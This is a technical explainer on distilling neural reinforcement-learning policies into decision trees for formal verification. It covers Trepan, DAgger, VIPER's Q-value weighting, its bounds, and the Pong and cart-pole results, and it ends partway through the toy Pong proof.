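# Distilling neural policies into decision trees and programs for verification

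## The verification problem and the tools available before 2018

Distilling a neural policy means training a simpler controller, the *distilled policy*, to imitate a neural network, the *teacher*, that already controls a system well. The distilled policy is usually a decision tree, a short program, or a set of linear rules that each cover one region of the input. Engineers do this because they can seldom prove that the teacher is safe but can often prove something about the distilled policy. The method took its present form in 2018, when researchers applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Most of its parts are older and come from attempts to explain neural networks, the compression of large classifiers, industrial process control, and robotics.

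### A controlled system and what one can prove about it

In cart-pole, the usual teaching example, a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and a controller pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. In the version used in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), the *state* is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* is one number, the sideways force on the cart. A *policy*, or controller, maps each state to an action. Time advances in steps, and each step earns a reward, such as one point while the pole stands. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in the run.

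Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return. A high return is weak evidence of safety because rare failures barely change the average. A policy that drops the pole in one run out of ten thousand earns nearly the same average return as a policy that never drops it.

Some safety requirements concern only the policy. One example is that the force stays between −10 and +10 newtons for every state in a given range. Another is robustness, which requires that a small change in the state leave the action unchanged. Proving such a property requires the exact definition of the policy and a range of states, but no model of how the cart and pole move.

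"The pole never falls" is a *closed-loop* property, which means that it concerns the controller and the system together over time. Bastani and colleagues wrote it as a formula: if all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05, then the pole's deviation from upright stays within a fixed limit at every later step. Proving this also requires a model of the dynamics, a function that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Bastani and colleagues noted that the proof is difficult because the formula covers infinitely many steps and the dynamics of cart-pole are nonlinear. Because the model only approximates the physical cart, the guarantee from any proof extends to the cart only as far as the model is accurate.

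One standard way to handle infinitely many steps is to find an *inductive invariant*. This is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and one step of the closed-loop dynamics from any state in the set must end in the set. If such a set exists, the system starts inside it and can never leave, so it stays safe however long it runs.

### Why a tree is easier to check than a network

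A system with one state variable can illustrate both kinds of proof. Let θ be the tilt of a pole in degrees. Without control, the tilt grows by a fifth at each step. The controller adds a correction u, so the next tilt is 1.2θ + u. The controller is a decision tree with three leaves: u = −1 if θ is above 1, u = +1 if θ is below −1, and u = 0 otherwise. The pole starts within 1 degree of upright, and a tilt beyond 4 degrees counts as a fall.

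The controller property "u stays between −1 and +1" takes three glances, one for each leaf. For the closed-loop property, the interval from −4 to 4 is a candidate invariant, and each leaf again gives one case to check:

| Leaf | States in the candidate set that reach it | Correction u | Next tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 < θ ≤ 4 | −1 | above 0.2, at most 3.8 |
| 2 | −4 ≤ θ < −1 | +1 | at least −3.8, below −0.2 |
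| 3 | −1 ≤ θ ≤ 1 | 0 | between −1.2 and 1.2 |

Every entry in the last column lies between −4 and 4, so the pole never falls. If the pole starts at 5.5 degrees, only one of the two properties holds. The correction stays within its bounds, but the tilt rises to 5.6 degrees, then 5.72, and keeps growing. The proof also depends on the model. If the tilt grew by 30% at each step instead of 20%, a tilt of 4 would lead to 4.2, and the interval would no longer be an invariant.

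The check was short because each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a conjunction of inequalities, and the policy does one simple thing wherever they all hold. A tree with k leaves therefore gives k cases per step. The inequalities are especially simple in *axis-aligned* trees, which compare one variable with a threshold at each test, and they are still linear in *oblique* trees, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a threshold.

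Most modern neural networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A network with two of them can do the same task sensibly: u = 1 − max(0, θ + 1) + max(0, θ − 1). The output is +1 for tilts below −1, −1 for tilts above 1, and −θ in between. Each unit is either active (z is positive and passes through) or inactive (the output is zero), and once the status of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. Two units have four combinations of statuses, but only three are possible, because having the first unit inactive and the second active would require θ to be below −1 and above 1 at once.

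At this size, the network is no harder to verify than the tree. But each additional unit doubles the number of combinations, so a modest controller with two hidden layers of 64 units has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Most are empty, like the fourth one above, and verification software can rule out many at a time. In the worst case, though, the work grows exponentially with the number of units. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues described verifying such properties for deep networks as "typically very inefficient if not infeasible".

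A decision tree avoids the combinatorial explosion of cases within a single step, but closed-loop proofs can still require a lot of computation. Without an invariant, a verifier has to follow the system step by step, and a three-leaf tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of leaves over ten steps.

Bastani and colleagues tried an existing method for training a tree directly on the task, without a network, and found that it did not scale even to cart-pole. This is why the tree is instead trained to imitate a neural network teacher, an approach that researchers in several fields had already used for other reasons.

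### Trees extracted from networks

The common algorithm for training a decision tree is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published as a book in 1984. Starting from a table of labelled examples, CART tries every variable and every threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed. A usual measure of mixture is one minus the sum of the squared class shares, so a group with two equally common labels scores 0.5 and a group with a single label scores 0. CART then splits each group in the same way until the groups are pure or small. It is greedy, meaning it never revisits a split. Groups deeper in the tree contain fewer examples, so the lowest splits are based on very little data.

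Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used this weakness to argue for learning from a network. Their algorithm, Trepan, treats the trained network as an oracle, a black box that labels any input. At a node deep in the tree, Trepan generates as many inputs as it needs, all satisfying the tests on the path to that node, and uses the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before every split. Trepan first expands the node with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. If 20% of inputs reach a node and the tree and network disagree on 30% of them, the node scores 0.06. Trepan expands it before a node that 5% of inputs reach, with disagreement on half of them, which scores 0.025.

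Craven and Shavlik measured *fidelity*, now a standard metric, which is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same label. They distinguished it from accuracy, the percentage on which the tree's label is correct. They ran Trepan on four classification tasks, with trees of at most 15 internal nodes, and compared it with two algorithms that learned from the data alone: C4.5, a close relative of CART, and ID2-of-3, which uses the same richer type of test as Trepan.

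| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that learned from the network beat those that learned from the data on every task, though the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. ID2-of-3 used the same type of test as Trepan and did worse, so the gain seems to come mostly from learning from the network. Trepan's trees were also small, averaging 10 internal nodes on the protein-coding task, compared with 155 for C4.5.

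Trepan was designed to make networks comprehensible, however, and two of its features are awkward for proofs. First, its tests take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". A "2 of 3" test is equivalent to three alternative conjunctions, and larger tests expand into many more, so a leaf no longer stands for one list of inequalities. Second, a fidelity of 85.7% means that the tree and the network disagree on one promoter in seven. That is close enough for a reader who wants a general understanding of the network, but a safety proof for the tree does not carry over to the network, because the disagreements may be exactly where the network fails.

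Other extraction methods of the period relied more closely on the network's internals. According to Craven and Shavlik, several approximated each hidden unit by an on-off threshold and extracted conjunctive rules, but the rule sets were typically far too complex to understand. They also mention a 1995 method by Sebastian Thrun that could verify whether a given rule was consistent with a network but had no procedure for finding concise rules. Thrun's method is an early example of checking a simple description against the network itself rather than testing it on samples.

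A decade later the same technique was used again, this time to make models smaller and faster. The best classifiers of the time were often ensembles, which combine the votes of hundreds or thousands of models, and these were too large or too slow for hand-held computers, hearing aids or very large test sets. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) presented a method for compressing an ensemble into a smaller, faster model by labelling a large supply of inputs with the ensemble and training the small model on those labels. Later work called this distillation and used deep networks as the teachers. Bastani and colleagues took from this literature the idea that deep networks perform better because they are easier to train, not because simpler models cannot represent equally good solutions. If that holds for control, a good small tree may exist even where direct training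 cannot find it. This is an empirical hypothesis that may hold for some tasks and not others.

### Controllers that were already tables

Control engineers had separately developed verifiable piecewise controllers without neural networks. Model predictive control is widely used where a system has hard limits on its inputs and states. At each step, a computer solves an optimisation problem over the next several steps, applies the first action of the resulting plan, and starts again from the new state. This repeated optimisation takes too much computation for small or fast devices.

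*Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) showed how to do the optimisation in advance for linear systems with constraints. The optimal action is a continuous, *piecewise affine* function of the state, meaning that the state space divides into finitely many polyhedral regions, and on each region the action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, 2002) gives a fuller treatment, including the algorithm that computes these regions. A device then only has to find the region that contains the current state and evaluate that region's formula.

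Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad (2002), in *Evaluation of Piecewise Affine Control via Binary Search Tree*, used a decision tree to find the region containing the state quickly. Each internal node tests which side of a hyperplane the state lies on, and each leaf holds one affine control law. At each node, the algorithm picks the hyperplane that leaves the fewest candidate laws on whichever side has more. A region that straddles the hyperplane goes into both branches, so the tree can have many more nodes than there are regions, but its depth grows only logarithmically with the number of regions. In one example with 213 regions, a region-by-region search needed up to 20,668 arithmetic operations, while the tree needed at most 116. For a traction-control problem with five state variables, the tree reduced the worst case from 68,834 operations to 156.

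Later work would call this an oblique tree with affine leaves. Unlike Trepan's trees, it computes exactly the same function as the controller it replaces, so there is no *distillation gap* (the loss of return relative to the teacher). According to Bemporad, the explicit controller inherits all the stability and performance properties of the original, so proofs of those properties apply to it without further argument.

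Tøndel and Johansen (2002), in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, gave the dramatic growth in the number of regions as the main drawback of the approach. A ReLU network is also a piecewise-affine function, and researchers face the same trade-off between exactness and size when they convert networks into trees without approximation.

### Why copying a teacher's runs fails, and DAgger

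The approach used in Trepan and model compression is incomplete for controllers because a controller's inputs, unlike a classifier's, depend on its own earlier actions.

Suppose one records the states that the teacher passes through, labels each with the teacher's action, and trains a tree on the pairs. Let ε be the rate at which the tree disagrees with the teacher on those states, and let each step of a run cost between 0 and 1. The chance that the tree makes a first mistake somewhere in T steps is at most about Tε. After that mistake the system may be in a state that the teacher never reached, for which the training data hold no example, and nothing limits the errors that follow. Up to T steps may then cost the maximum. Multiplying the two gives the bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,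 state for this approach, where J is the expected total cost of a run:

J(distilled) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The bound is tight in the sense that, on some problems, the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 1,000, which is the most a run of that length can cost, so 99.9% fidelity on the teacher's own states guarantees nothing about the student's cost.

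Experiments in the same paper show this mechanism. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned to steer from a human driver on a track with no barriers. Training on more laps did not reduce how often it fell off the track, because the human's laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the controller copied a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so it had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there.

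The remedy of Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the learner drive and uses the teacher only to label what happens:

1. Run the teacher for several trajectories, record each state together with the teacher's action, and train a first distilled policy on these pairs.
2. Run the current distilled policy in the system and record the states it reaches. As an option, hand control back to the teacher on a random fraction of the steps, with a fraction that shrinks from round to round.
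3. For every recorded state, look up what the teacher would have done there, and add the pair to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new distilled policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.
5. After N rounds, return whichever of the policies does best on validation runs.

The third step is laborious for a human teacher but takes only one network evaluation per state with a neural teacher, which is part of why the algorithm suits distillation so well. In the racing game, the DAgger policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each, while SMILe, an earlier iterative method, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

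The guarantee changes accordingly. For a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(distilled) ≤ J(teacher) + u·T·ε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the average error of the best policy in the chosen class, measured on the states that the learners reached, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. The proof compares hybrid runs in which the distilled policy acts for the first t steps and the teacher acts for the rest. Moving the handover by one step changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up T such moves gives the middle term. With the numbers used above and u = 2, the bound on the extra cost is 2 plus a constant, instead of 1,000.

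How much this helps depends on u. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows linearly with the horizon. If one mistake can be fatal, u is of order T and the cost again grows quadratically. Bastani and colleagues observe that cart-pole is of the second kind, since a fallen pole forfeits all later reward, and the same will be true of most tasks for which anyone wants a safety proof. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which decision trees do not have, so for them DAgger is only a well-motivated heuristic. Bastani and colleagues designed their 2018 algorithm, VIPER, to address the first weakness, the weak bound when u is large. Even where the bound applies in full, it limits only the expected cost, so a single run can still go badly and safety must be proved separately.

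### What a distilled policy is for

Engineers can use a distilled policy and a proof about it in different ways, and the proof's value depends on the use.

The simplest option is to deploy the distilled policy and discard the network. The proof then applies directly to the deployed controller, to the extent that the environment model is accurate. The drawback is any performance lost in imitating the network.

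Engineers can also let the network control the system and use the distilled policy as a backup. A run-time monitor, or *shield*, checks each of the network's actions before it takes effect. If an action would take the system outside the set of states that the proof covers, the shield substitutes the verified policy's action. This preserves the network's performance wherever it behaves safely, but the proof has to cover the combined system.

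The most ambitious use of a distilled policy is to treat it as evidence about the original network, which then runs unguarded. Puiutta and Veith's (2020) survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most explanation methods likewise imitate and simplify a complex model instead of building a simple one from the start. A safety claim, however, requires a limit on how far the two controllers can differ, as well as evidence that they are similar.

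In the tilting pole example, such a limit is enough to extend a proof about the tree to the network. The three-leaf tree and the two-unit network agree exactly for tilts beyond 1 degree, and within 1 degree their corrections differ by at most 1. From a tilt within 1 degree, the tree's correction gives a next tilt of at most 1.2 degrees in either direction, so the network's gives at most 2.2, which is well inside the interval from −4 to 4. The invariant proved for the tree therefore also holds for the network. This step is valid because 1 is the worst-case difference over every state in the interval. A fidelity score from sampled runs, however high, would not justify it.

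## How VIPER turns a neural policy into a decision tree (2018)

DAgger treats every disagreement between a distilled policy and its teacher as equally bad, even though some do far more harm than others. In cart-pole, a push in either direction does little harm while the pole stands upright, but one wrong push ends the run when the pole is about to tip over. VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction), which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, keeps DAgger's loop but changes how much each state counts in training. A small tree cannot copy a network everywhere, so VIPER directs the tree's few splits towards the states where a copying error does more harm.

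### The cost of a wrong action

VIPER needs the teacher's *Q-function* as well as its actions. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a Q-function alongside the policy. Q(s,a) is the return the teacher would get from state s onwards if it took action a now and followed its policy afterwards. The *value* V(s) is the return if the teacher follows its policy from the start. The difference V(s) − Q(s,a) is therefore the return lost by taking action a once and then following the teacher's policy.

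VIPER reduces these prices to one weight per state, the price of the worst action:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), with the minimum over all actions a

Suppose that V is 100 in two cart-pole states. In the first, the pole is upright and a wrong push lowers the return to 99, so the weight is 1. In the second, the pole is about to fall and a wrong push lowers the return to 0, so the weight is 100. Bastani and colleagues call the second a *critical state*, one where failing to take the teacher's action loses all later reward. If the data contain 990 states like the first and 10 critical ones, the critical states are 1% of the examples but have about half of the total weight (1,000 out of 1,990).

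### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are a simulator of the system, the teacher, its Q-function, a number of rounds N and a number of runs per round M. The dataset starts empty. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect data as in DAgger: run the latest tree M times (in the first round, the teacher), label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, and add the pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
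2. Draw a new dataset from the whole collection, picking each pair with a probability proportional to w(s).
3. Fit a decision tree to the new dataset with CART.

After N rounds, VIPER returns the tree that does best on validation runs. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 runs each.

Without the second step, this is DAgger. Resampling has the same effect in expectation as rewriting CART to minimise a weighted error, but it works with unmodified software. A state with 100 times the weight is drawn about 100 times as often, and because CART counts examples, the state has that much more influence on the splits. The final selection compares trees by their return, not by their agreement with the teacher, so a round that produces a bad tree does no harm. Methods for teams of agents, such as *MAVIPER* (2022) and *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), build on the same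 loop.

### When the teacher has no Q-function

The Pong teacher was a deep Q-network, which estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a network that outputs a probability for each action. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues set Q(s,a) = log π*(s,a), the logarithm of the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s.

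The justification comes from the maximum-entropy formulation of reinforcement learning, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, write out. It assumes that the teacher picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

π*(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′), with the sum over all actions a′

Taking logarithms gives log π*(s,a) = Q(s,a) minus a term that is the same for every action in that state. This term cancels between two actions, so the difference in their log-probabilities equals the difference in their Q-values. If V(s) is the value of the teacher's preferred action, the weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest action probabilities. For action probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the weight is log 98, or about 4.6. For 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is about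 0.29, so VIPER samples the first state about 16 times as often as the second.

This substitute uses the teacher's confidence to estimate the stakes in each state, so a harmless state and a dangerous one get the same weight if the teacher is equally confident in both. Log-probabilities are also not in units of return, so a small weighted error no longer limits how much return the tree can lose. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, avoided the substitute by running the weighted method only with deep Q-network teachers.

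Knowledge of the system can also identify the critical states. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes trees that imitate a PPO controller for an electricity grid. The training set includes only states where at least one power line's load indicator exceeds 0.85, just below the region near 0.9 where the controller actively intervenes. This rule needs no Q-values, but it works only if engineers know in advance which measurement indicates danger.

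### From wrong actions to lost return

A lemma in the 2018 paper connects the price of single actions to the return of a whole run. Let ℓ(π) be the average of V(s) − Q(s,π(s)) over the T steps of a run, on the states that the policy π itself reaches. Then

T·ℓ(π) = J(π) − J(π*)

where J is the expected total cost, in this case minus the return. The right-hand side is the distillation gap, so the lemma says that the gap is exactly the sum of the prices of the distilled policy's actions.

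The proof uses the same hybrid runs as the proof of DAgger's bound. Moving the handover to the teacher one step later lowers the expected return by exactly the average loss from the distilled policy's action at that step, whereas DAgger's proof only bounds that loss by u. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) uses this result under its common name, the performance difference lemma.

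Minimising ℓ directly is hard because it is not convex in the policy's parameters. Bastani and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound, the weight w(s) multiplied by a convex stand-in for the error count, such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines. DAgger with this loss is *Q-DAgger*. They proved that after enough rounds, with high probability, at least one of its policies satisfies

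J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε + Õ(1)

Here π̂ is the distilled policy, ε is the lowest average weighted loss that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all rounds, and Õ(1) is a remainder that is constant apart from logarithmic factors.

DAgger's bound has the term uTε where Q-DAgger's has Tε. Here u is the cost of the worst single error, which can grow in proportion to T in a task with critical states. The bounds also define ε differently. DAgger's ε counts errors, while Q-DAgger's multiplies each error by w(s), which can be as large as u. Q-DAgger's bound is therefore better only when the errors fall on states with low weights.

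Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, and 1% of states are critical, with weight 1,000, while the rest have weight 1. If the best tree errs on 5% of the ordinary states and none of the critical ones, its error rate is 0.0495, ignoring the convex surrogate loss. DAgger's bound on the extra cost is then 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.0495 = 49,500, which is useless because a run's total cost is at most 1,000. Q-DAgger's bound is 1,000 × 0.0495 = 49.5, plus the remainder. If the tree instead errs only on a tenth of the critical states, its error rate falls to 0.001, but both bounds are 1,000, so neither rules out total failure.

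The theorem requires far more rounds than are used in practice. The number grows with the square of the product of T and the largest weight. For cart-pole with 200 steps and a largest weight of about 200, that is on the order of 1.6 billion rounds, before constants and logarithmic factors. Ross and colleagues' finite-sample bound for DAgger has the same form, with u in place of the largest weight.

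Methods that learn from the long-run cost of actions existed before 2018. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) introduced AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger that tries an action at a random moment, observes the cost the expert then incurs, and trains the learner to choose low-cost actions. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) gives a bound for AggreVaTe that also has no separate factor u. In practice, Q-DAgger has the advantage of needing no extra trials, because a neural teacher already has an estimate for every action. It also reduces these estimates to one weight per state, so any ordinary classification algorithm can do the fitting.

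### High fidelity with no return

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small problem in which the policy that agrees more with the teacher performs much worse. With their parameter k set to 9, the problem has a row of 19 states numbered from −9 to 9, and a run starts at state 0. The actions are left, right and down. Going down is possible only from state −8 and leads to a goal worth 30. State 9, at the right end, is worth 30 − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. State −9, at the left end, is worth nothing. The run moves to a terminal state after reaching the goal or either end, or after taking an action that is unavailable in the current state. The horizon is T = 3(k + 1) = 30 steps.

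The teacher moves left to state −8, then goes down and earns 30. The distilled policy must be one of two crude rules, "always left" or "always right". "Always left" matches the teacher until state −8, where it continues past the goal and earns nothing. "Always right" earns 30 − α, even though it differs from the teacher at every state from 0 to 8.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the teacher | 1 | 9 |
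| Fidelity over the 10 decisions | 90% | 10% |
| Fidelity over all 30 steps | 96.7% | 70% |
| Return | 0 | 30 − α |
| Average price of an action, ℓ | 1 | α/30 |

The two fidelity rows differ in how they treat the terminal state. Both rules reach it after ten decisions and spend the remaining 20 steps there. The first row leaves those steps out, and the second counts them as agreement, since there is nothing left to decide. The proof in the 2018 paper gives disagreement rates of 1/T and 1 − 1/T, or 1/30 and 29/30, because it leaves out the terminal state but still divides by the full horizon. The 29/30 figure is too high whether or not the terminal steps are counted. This does not affect the theorem, which is only that the left rule's disagreement rate shrinks as T grows while the right rule's does not. By direct count, the right rule's rate over all steps tends to one third as T grows.

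The lemma explains why the right rule does so well. Eight of its nine errors don't reduce the reward, since a teacher taking over after any of them would still have time to walk back to the goal. The other error, moving from state 8 to state 9, reduces it by α, while the left rule's single error reduces it by 30.

The left rule would still score better under VIPER's weights in this example. At every state from −8 to 8, at least one action loses the whole 30 (going down at most states, going left at state −8), so every state has a weight of 30. The average weighted error is 1 for the left rule and 9 for the right rule, the same ranking that fidelity gives. The weights do not reflect the difference between the true loss ℓ and the error count because w(s) depends on the worst possible action, which the right rule never takes. Li and colleagues made a related criticism, that VIPER's tree learning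 separates right actions from wrong ones without ranking the wrong ones. Their algorithm, Dpic, scores each candidate split by the loss from the action the tree would take. They found that this objective alone works well only for large trees, so they added a penalty for each disagreement with the neural policy, regardless of the loss.

Higher fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee a higher return unless all disagreements with the teacher reduce return by roughly the same amount, which they seldom do in control. A policy can earn nothing at 90% fidelity and almost the full return at 10%. Li and colleagues' experiments on Pong, with trees limited to size 80, show that return can also differ from fidelity when fidelity is measured as the statistical distance between the states that the tree and the teacher visit. The trees from VIPER and Dpic had comparable returns, although the distance was 0.34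 for VIPER and 0.09 for Dpic. A version of VIPER trained only on the teacher's runs had what Li and colleagues called equivalent fidelity, yet it scored −7.6 against 21.0.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) still measures distillation quality by plain agreement, the share of 20,000 held-out states on which the tree and the network choose the same action. This measure gives a disagreement just before a collision the same weight as one in open space. The trees have about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20.

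### Where the theorem stops

The bound on return covers Q-DAgger with a convex loss. VIPER fits trees with CART, whose loss is not convex, so the bound does not apply, and no other theorem bounds how much return a VIPER tree loses. Bastani and colleagues say the procedure is a heuristic.

The DAgger argument needs a learner whose average *regret* approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Regret is the learner's total loss over the rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Li and Zhang showed that no learner can guarantee this in general if it must output policies from the given class. For every horizon of at least three steps, they constructed a task, a teacher and a class of policies for which the total regret of any such learner grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a worst-case result over tasks and policy classes, so it does not imply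 that VIPER will fail on cart-pole or Pong. But it does mean that replacing CART with a better tree learner would not be enough to give a general guarantee.

Li and Zhang address this by letting the learner output mixtures of policies from the class. Doing so restores a guarantee on expected cost, but the result is poorly suited to verification because a proof would have to cover every tree in the mixture.

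In practice, the missing guarantee matters less for safety than for performance. A user can measure the finished tree's return by running it, and can prove safety properties of the tree without considering how VIPER found it.

### Tree size on Atari Pong

Bastani and colleagues' main evidence for the weights comes from the Atari game Pong. A match has 21 rounds, each worth +1 or −1, so a perfect return is 21. The teacher took screen images as input and averaged 21.0 over 50 runs. The tree instead took symbolic inputs extracted from the image, mainly the positions and velocities of the ball and the paddle.

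They trained trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16, using VIPER and using DAgger with the plain error count, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each level of return:

| Return | VIPER tree | DAgger tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes | 4 |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes | 27 |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes | 10 |

Each leaf adds a case to a proof, so a tree a tenth of the size makes verification considerably easier. Bastani and colleagues suggest that VIPER's trees are smaller because they prioritize accuracy on critical states. Even VIPER's tree needs six times as many nodes for the last step, from 20 to 21.

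Later work has only partly confirmed the advantage. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) accepts that VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger but finds that they still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) contradicts the size claim, finding that DAgger and Q-DAgger trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well on average on the original Atari version of Pong.

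They offer three possible explanations. The teacher's Q-values may have been poor estimates, their trees were oblique, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The first seems especially plausible because their Atari teachers were PPO networks, for which the weights have to come from log π, whereas Bastani and colleagues' Pong teacher had a real Q-function. How they limited tree size could matter too. Under a depth limit, CART can keep splitting every branch until it reaches the limit, even where another split gains little. Under a leaf limit, it has to choose which splits to make, which may remove much of the waste in DAgger's trees.

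The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, which distilled about 40,000 policies, provides more support for the weights. On four Atari games with symbolic inputs and deep Q-network teachers, Q-DAgger gave the highest returns of the methods tested, although the distilled policies had lower returns on average than their teachers. The comparison pools trees, linear policies and small networks, and uses only five repetitions per method, so it is modest evidence about trees in particular.

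Li and colleagues trained trees of six sizes on cart-pole and two other classic control tasks, using only the teacher's runs, without DAgger's loop. They did this with and without VIPER's weighted resampling. Resampling gave a lower return than plain imitation in 13 of the 18 settings, a higher one in three and the same in two. One possible reason is that resampling repeats a few heavily weighted states many times, leaving CART with fewer distinct examples. The evidence is firmer for VIPER's other ingredient, training on the states that the tree itself reaches. In Li and colleagues' Pong experiment, it raised the return from −7.6 to 21.0. Kohler and colleagues (2025) also found that DAgger clearly outperformed imitation from the teacher's runs alone on both classic control and simulated robots.

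### Cart-pole with and without a teacher

The remaining comparison in the 2018 paper tests whether the teacher is necessary. Fitted Q iteration, as Bastani and colleagues implemented it, learns a tree for cart-pole directly from experience. A small neural network estimates Q-values, and the algorithm retrains a decision tree policy at every step to act on them. After 200,000 runs of the system, the tree had a return of 104.3 out of a possible 200. VIPER reached 200 with far fewer runs, even counting those that trained its teacher.

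More tellingly, VIPER's tree needed only three nodes (one test and two leaves) to earn the full 200 on a version of the task in which the cart also has to move to the right. Any tree-learning method could produce a tree that simple, so the poor result of fitted Q iteration cannot be due to a limit on what trees can represent. For cart-pole at least, this supports the idea Bastani and colleagues took from model compression, that the difficulty lies in finding a good small model and that a network can guide the search. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, they extracted a much larger tree, with 9,757 nodes, that still earned slightly less than its teacher.

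## What was proved about the first extracted trees (2018)

Bastani and colleagues used existing solvers to check four properties of trees extracted with VIPER. The results differ a good deal in strength. The proof for a toy version of Pong covers unlimited play under the game's exact equations. Both cart-pole proofs use approximate dynamics. One covers only ten steps, and the other proves stability for a tree whose teacher was not a neural network.

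| Task | Property | Teacher | Model of the system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | Neural network | Exact | Failed, then proved after a repair |
| Cart-pole safety | The pole stays near upright for ten steps | Neural network | Linear approximation | Proved |
| Cart-pole stability | The system settles at rest with the pole upright | Classical control algorithm | Polynomial approximation | Proved close to upright |
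| Atari Pong robustness | Small changes in the state leave the action unchanged | Neural network | None needed | Exact radius at five states |

### Toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no model of the dynamics of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that a tree never loses at it. They wrote a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position along the bottom edge. The ball bounces without losing speed, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom edge and misses the paddle. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step.

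The teacher, a network with 600 neurons, averaged the maximum return of 250 (one point per step) over 50 runs. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and also earned the maximum return.

Bastani and colleagues reduced the claim that the player never loses, which covers infinitely many steps, to a claim about 40 steps. The reduced claim is that a ball falling from anywhere in the top half of the screen will be rising at some point in the next 40 steps. Only the paddle can turn a falling ball around, so if the ball is rising, the paddle must have hit it. The ball then bounces off the ceiling and falls from the top half again, so the same claim covers every later return. The limit is 40 because a ball moving at the minimum speed of 1 unit per step takes 40 steps to cross the screen and come back, and without a minimum speed no fixed number of steps would be enough.

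The encoding uses the fact that both the game and the tree are piecewise linear. Between bounces, the next state is a linear function of the current one. A bounce reverses one velocity, and each leaf of the tree moves the paddle in one fixed way. The state space therefore divides into regions S₁, …, S_k, each with its own linear rule β_i, and every step t adds the constraint

if s_{t−1} is in S_i, then s_t = β_i s_{t−1}, for every region i

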